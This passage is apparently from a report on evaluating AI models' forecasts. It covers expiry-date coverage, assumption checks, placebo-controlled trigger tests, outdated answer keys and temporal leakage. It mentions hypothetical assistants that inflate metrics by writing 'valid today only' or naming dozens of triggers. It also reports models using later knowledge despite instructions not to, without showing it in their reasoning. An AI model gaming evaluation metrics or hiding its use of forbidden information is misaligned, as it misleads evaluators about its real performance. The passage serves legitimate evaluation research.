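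CruxBench shows whether an event mattered to traders, but not whether the model's own forecast would move, or move by the amount the model had stated. Other benchmarks test the behaviour less directly. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a judge model rates the reasoning behind forecasts on five criteria. One is whether the reasoning recognises uncertainty, which an answer could do without naming an assumption. *Chronocept* (2025) describes how long a statement stays valid as a probability distribution over time. That would be a good way to express an expiry date, but the statements are not a model's own answers.

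The tests below are therefore proposals, and their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### How many claims held, and for how long?

Suppose an assistant marks 1,000 claims as 80% likely to hold until a stated date. The evaluator checks each claim on its date and calculates the share that still hold, called the coverage, which should be about 80%. With 1,000 independent claims, chance would rarely move the coverage by more than 2.5 percentage points, but with 100 it could move it by eight. The claims should cover unrelated subjects, since one election can change many answers at once.

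The evaluator has to measure the length of the periods as well as coverage, because an assistant that wrote "valid today only" beside every claim would almost never be wrong. The next table compares three assistants on a set of claims in which half the facts have a half-life of nine months and the other half 15 years.

| Expiry dates | Fast-changing facts that held | Slow-changing facts that held | All facts that held | Average period |
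|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 day |
| Six months for every claim | 63% | 98% | 80% | 6 months |
| 3 months for fast facts, 58 for slow | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30 months |

(The percentages are rounded.)

The second assistant's overall coverage is right only because two errors cancel out. More than a third of its fast-changing claims fail before their date, and readers have to check the slow-changing ones much too often. The evaluator should therefore report coverage and length for each kind of fact. It should also report separate figures for facts that have never changed before, as these may be harder to judge. The probe by Elbadry and colleagues scored only 0.777 on such facts, against 0.905 on the others.

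The answer key should come from dated records. To build *STALE* (2026), a test of AI agents' memories, researchers asked a model for the latest plausible date on which a new fact about a user would still apply. That date is usually later than the date on which the fact has an 80% chance of still being true, so honest expiry dates would look too early if they were graded against a key made this way.

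An evaluator could run one check immediately by changing only the date of the question, as Ahmed and colleagues did. For example, the assistant could be given a coach's contract that ends on June 30, 2027, and asked who coaches the club in January and again in April of that year. Both times, the expiry date it gives for its answer should be no later than June 30. An assistant that says "check again in six months" both times has ignored the contract.

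### Did the assistant name the right assumptions?

Evaluators can also use the branch forecasts described in the section on training to test whether an assistant's assumptions are informative. If the assistant's overall forecasts average a Brier score of 0.21 over several hundred settled questions, and its forecasts for the branches that happened average 0.19, the assumptions contain useful information. If the two scores are the same, the assistant could have left the assumptions out.

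Checking whether the assistant missed a more important assumption is harder. Reber and colleagues developed a method that could help. They had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, using a shared set of scouting reports, and then listed the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. Separately, the model read the reports and predicted which questions the forecasts would disagree on. The researchers took up to 25 questions from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists.

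Only 13.4% of the groups did, compared with the 39.2% expected from shuffling the questions between the lists at random. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ over free throws, but one actual difference was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

The method treats every disagreement as equally important, so it can't show how much the missed ones would have changed the forecast. It also misses assumptions that every run shares. If all nine forecasts of mortgage rates assumed inflation would stay below 3%, the method would not list that assumption, although readers would badly need to know it. To catch these, the evaluator could collect candidate assumptions from experts, tell fresh copies of the model to suppose each one is false, and see how far the forecast moves.

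### Testing a trigger with a placebo

A trigger test checks whether the model's forecast changes as the model predicted. For the mortgage trigger, the evaluator gives one fresh copy of the model a realistic report of 2.9% inflation, as in the simulation described earlier. Another copy gets a placebo, which is a report with the same source, date and length but no relevant information, such as a notice that the agency will publish its figures at a different time of day. A third copy gets no report, and its forecast is the baseline for measuring both changes. Each copy should answer several times.

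The evaluator also has to decide in advance how closely the actual change in a forecast must match the stated change. A reasonable rule would accept any change in the stated direction that is between half and one and a half times the stated size. For the stated fall from 70% to 45%, the rule would accept a fall of 12.5 to 37.5 percentage points.

Suppose the evaluator tests 200 triggers, and forecasts move as stated in 120 cases after the real report and in 30 after the placebo. The gap of 45 percentage points is about ten times its standard error, so the triggers carry information. Without the placebo, the evaluator would have credited the triggers with all 120 changes, although some forecasts would have moved that far after any report. The assistant was also wrong about its own reaction in the other 80 cases, so a reader should not treat the stated numbers as guaranteed.

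Researchers have used similar controls. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how far false news articles moved the forecasts of three small models. After they subtracted the effect of a neutral article, shifts of 13 to 22 percentage points remained. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the future of a computer game. Its Brier score barely changed when they added a placebo condition (0.165, against 0.169 without it), but rose to 0.360 when the condition was that a civilization had become a republic. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". (Since the score rose, this comparison doesn't show that the model reacted well.)

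Models usually accept an invented report without question. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), systems that searched for news once gave an invented event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts, and only 4–6% of the explanations included any doubt that it had happened. The evaluator should still turn off web search during the test, because an agent might notice that no other outlet has reported the event.

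#### Revisions that nobody saw coming

This test covers only triggers that the assistant thought of. To find out what it missed, the evaluator can ask for a new forecast on each question every week for six months, with real news, and check whether the assistant had named the cause of each large change. If 50 forecasts move by 20 points or more, and the assistant had named the cause of 15 of those changes, its triggers covered 30% of the large changes.

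An assistant could raise this figure by naming dozens of triggers, so the evaluator should allow only two or three per forecast. It also helps to compare them with triggers borrowed from another forecast on the same subject. If the borrowed ones cover 12 of the 50 changes, the assistant's own choices added little. No assistant will reach 100%, because some revisions come from rethinking old evidence, as when Murphy's agent realised that someone would have to redraw WorldAtlas's maps.

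### Counting unnecessary conditions

An assistant could do well on all these tests and still attach a condition to every answer. To check for this, an evaluator can mix 200 questions whose answers never change, such as when the Berlin Wall fell, with 200 whose answers may change and matter to the user. An assistant that adds conditions to 190 of the changeable answers and 170 of the permanent ones barely distinguishes between them. One that adds conditions to 160 of the changeable answers and 10 of the permanent ones misses more of the changeable answers, but readers have much better reason to heed its conditions.

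The permanent facts are essential to the test. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) describes asking 11 models whether a months-old fact about a user was still safe to assume. Half of the facts used a verb form that suggests something ongoing, like "is training", and half used a simple form, like "trains". Nine models answered "no" in every valid response for both forms, so the question couldn't show whether they had noticed the difference. Only Mistral Small 3.2's answers clearly varied with the verb, with 25 "no" answers out of 48 for the ongoing form and ten for the simple one.

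The evaluator should also vary the stakes while keeping the fact the same, for example by asking for a chief executive's name once for a contract and once for a quiz.

### When the answer key is out of date

A benchmark's official answers can also become outdated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the official answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with what they found online in July 2025. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

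| Benchmark | Released | Official answers out of date |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

A model with newer knowledge loses marks when the answer key is out of date. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that didn't match the official key 24% of the time.

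These figures probably overstate the problem. When people checked a sample of the answers found online, about 10% didn't match the evidence. The 64% figure for BoolQ is particularly hard to believe, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and random guesses would contradict the official answers only about half the time. Errors in finding or matching answers probably explain part of it.

In a test of expiry dates, an outdated answer key makes the assistant look better than it is. If 200 of 1,000 facts changed before their expiry dates but the key missed 50 of the changes, coverage would appear to be 85% instead of 80%. The evaluator should record when someone last checked each answer, and check again before scoring. With TDBench, updating the database also updates the questions and answers. *Position* (2026) proposes that benchmark scores should have their own validity periods, perhaps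 weeks for crowd workers' labels and months for a controlled study.

### Telling a model to forget

An evaluator could avoid waiting for outcomes by telling a model that it is January 2023, asking for forecasts, and comparing them with what happened. But a model trained on later text may have learned the outcomes. As in training, it could then recall when a fact changed instead of estimating how long it would last. In a trigger test, the same knowledge can make good triggers look bad, because a model that has learned where mortgage rates ended up may not change its forecast in response to an invented report.

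*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use later knowledge after being given an earlier date. In one task, the researchers asked for the exact date of an event that nobody could have predicted, such as a disaster, and told the model that the current date was a week, a month or a year before the event. The honest reply was that it couldn't know. The table shows how often models gave the date anyway, despite an explicit instruction not to use later information. It includes only events that the model could date correctly when asked normally.

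| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

Asking Gemini to check its own answer lowered the one-week figure to 20.0%. But when the task was to list notable research papers published before a certain date, no prompt brought leakage below 38% for any model.

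A model can also have a low leakage rate but give useless answers. When GPT-4o predicted share prices a year ahead, the instruction lowered its leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' rose from $72 to $491. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the quality of answers too, and an evaluator should measure the length of expiry periods for the same reason.

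Better prompts help but don't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the supposed cutoff in a sentence, recall relevant facts from before it, and then answer. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs ranging from the year of the event to nine years before it. The correct answer was always no. The model gave that answer 72.0% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 89.5% of the time with the recall prompts.

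The researchers also used questions that depend on a later event without mentioning it, which is closer to what a forecast requires. GPT-4o succeeded on 50.5% of these with the ordinary instruction and 66.4% with the recall prompts. Telling it to think step by step lowered its success rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions from Metaculus, some settled before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after them. As expected, the models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem, since about 98% of it contained no explicit reference to later events.

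A comparison of two models suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, did worse, with a score of 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Web search can also reveal the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the pages Google returned for 393 forecasting questions when searches were limited to earlier dates. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.10 when they used the pages that revealed most, compared with 0.24 when they used pages that revealed nothing. *Pitfalls in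 Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that websites often update pages without changing the publication date, and that an old article can appear beside current headlines. Using a copy of the web saved on the right date avoids these problems.

If an evaluator must use past questions, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much leakage improves the score. It compares a model's errors on questions settled before and after the model's cutoff, and uses forecasts people made at the time to adjust for differences in difficulty.

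### Waiting for the outcome, or simulating it

Live questions avoid this leakage because nobody knows the answers yet, but an evaluator who wants to check expiry dates eight months away has to wait eight months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The restraint test and the placebo test don't require outcomes, so an evaluator can run both before the developer releases the assistant.

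Evaluators can check expiry dates early, even when the dates are years away. Suppose an assistant says that each fact in a set is 80% likely to stay true for 58 months. If the facts change at a constant rate, about 2% should have changed after six months. If 10% have changed by then, the expiry dates are probably much too late.

Researchers can check forecasts about a simulated world right away. Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete over hundreds of turns. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen later. The researchers could also copy the saved game, turn a civilization into a republic or give it 500 gold, and let the copy continue. This lets researchers score forecasts of what happens both with and without the change, which is impossible in real life.

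However, these forecasts are about what happens if someone makes a change, and most triggers need a different kind. Lee and colleagues explain how to test that kind by running many games and counting how often events occur together, but they haven't released that part. Models' scores on the game also correlated at only 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's real-world questions, so good conditional forecasts in Freeciv would be weak evidence of good ones about mortgage rates.
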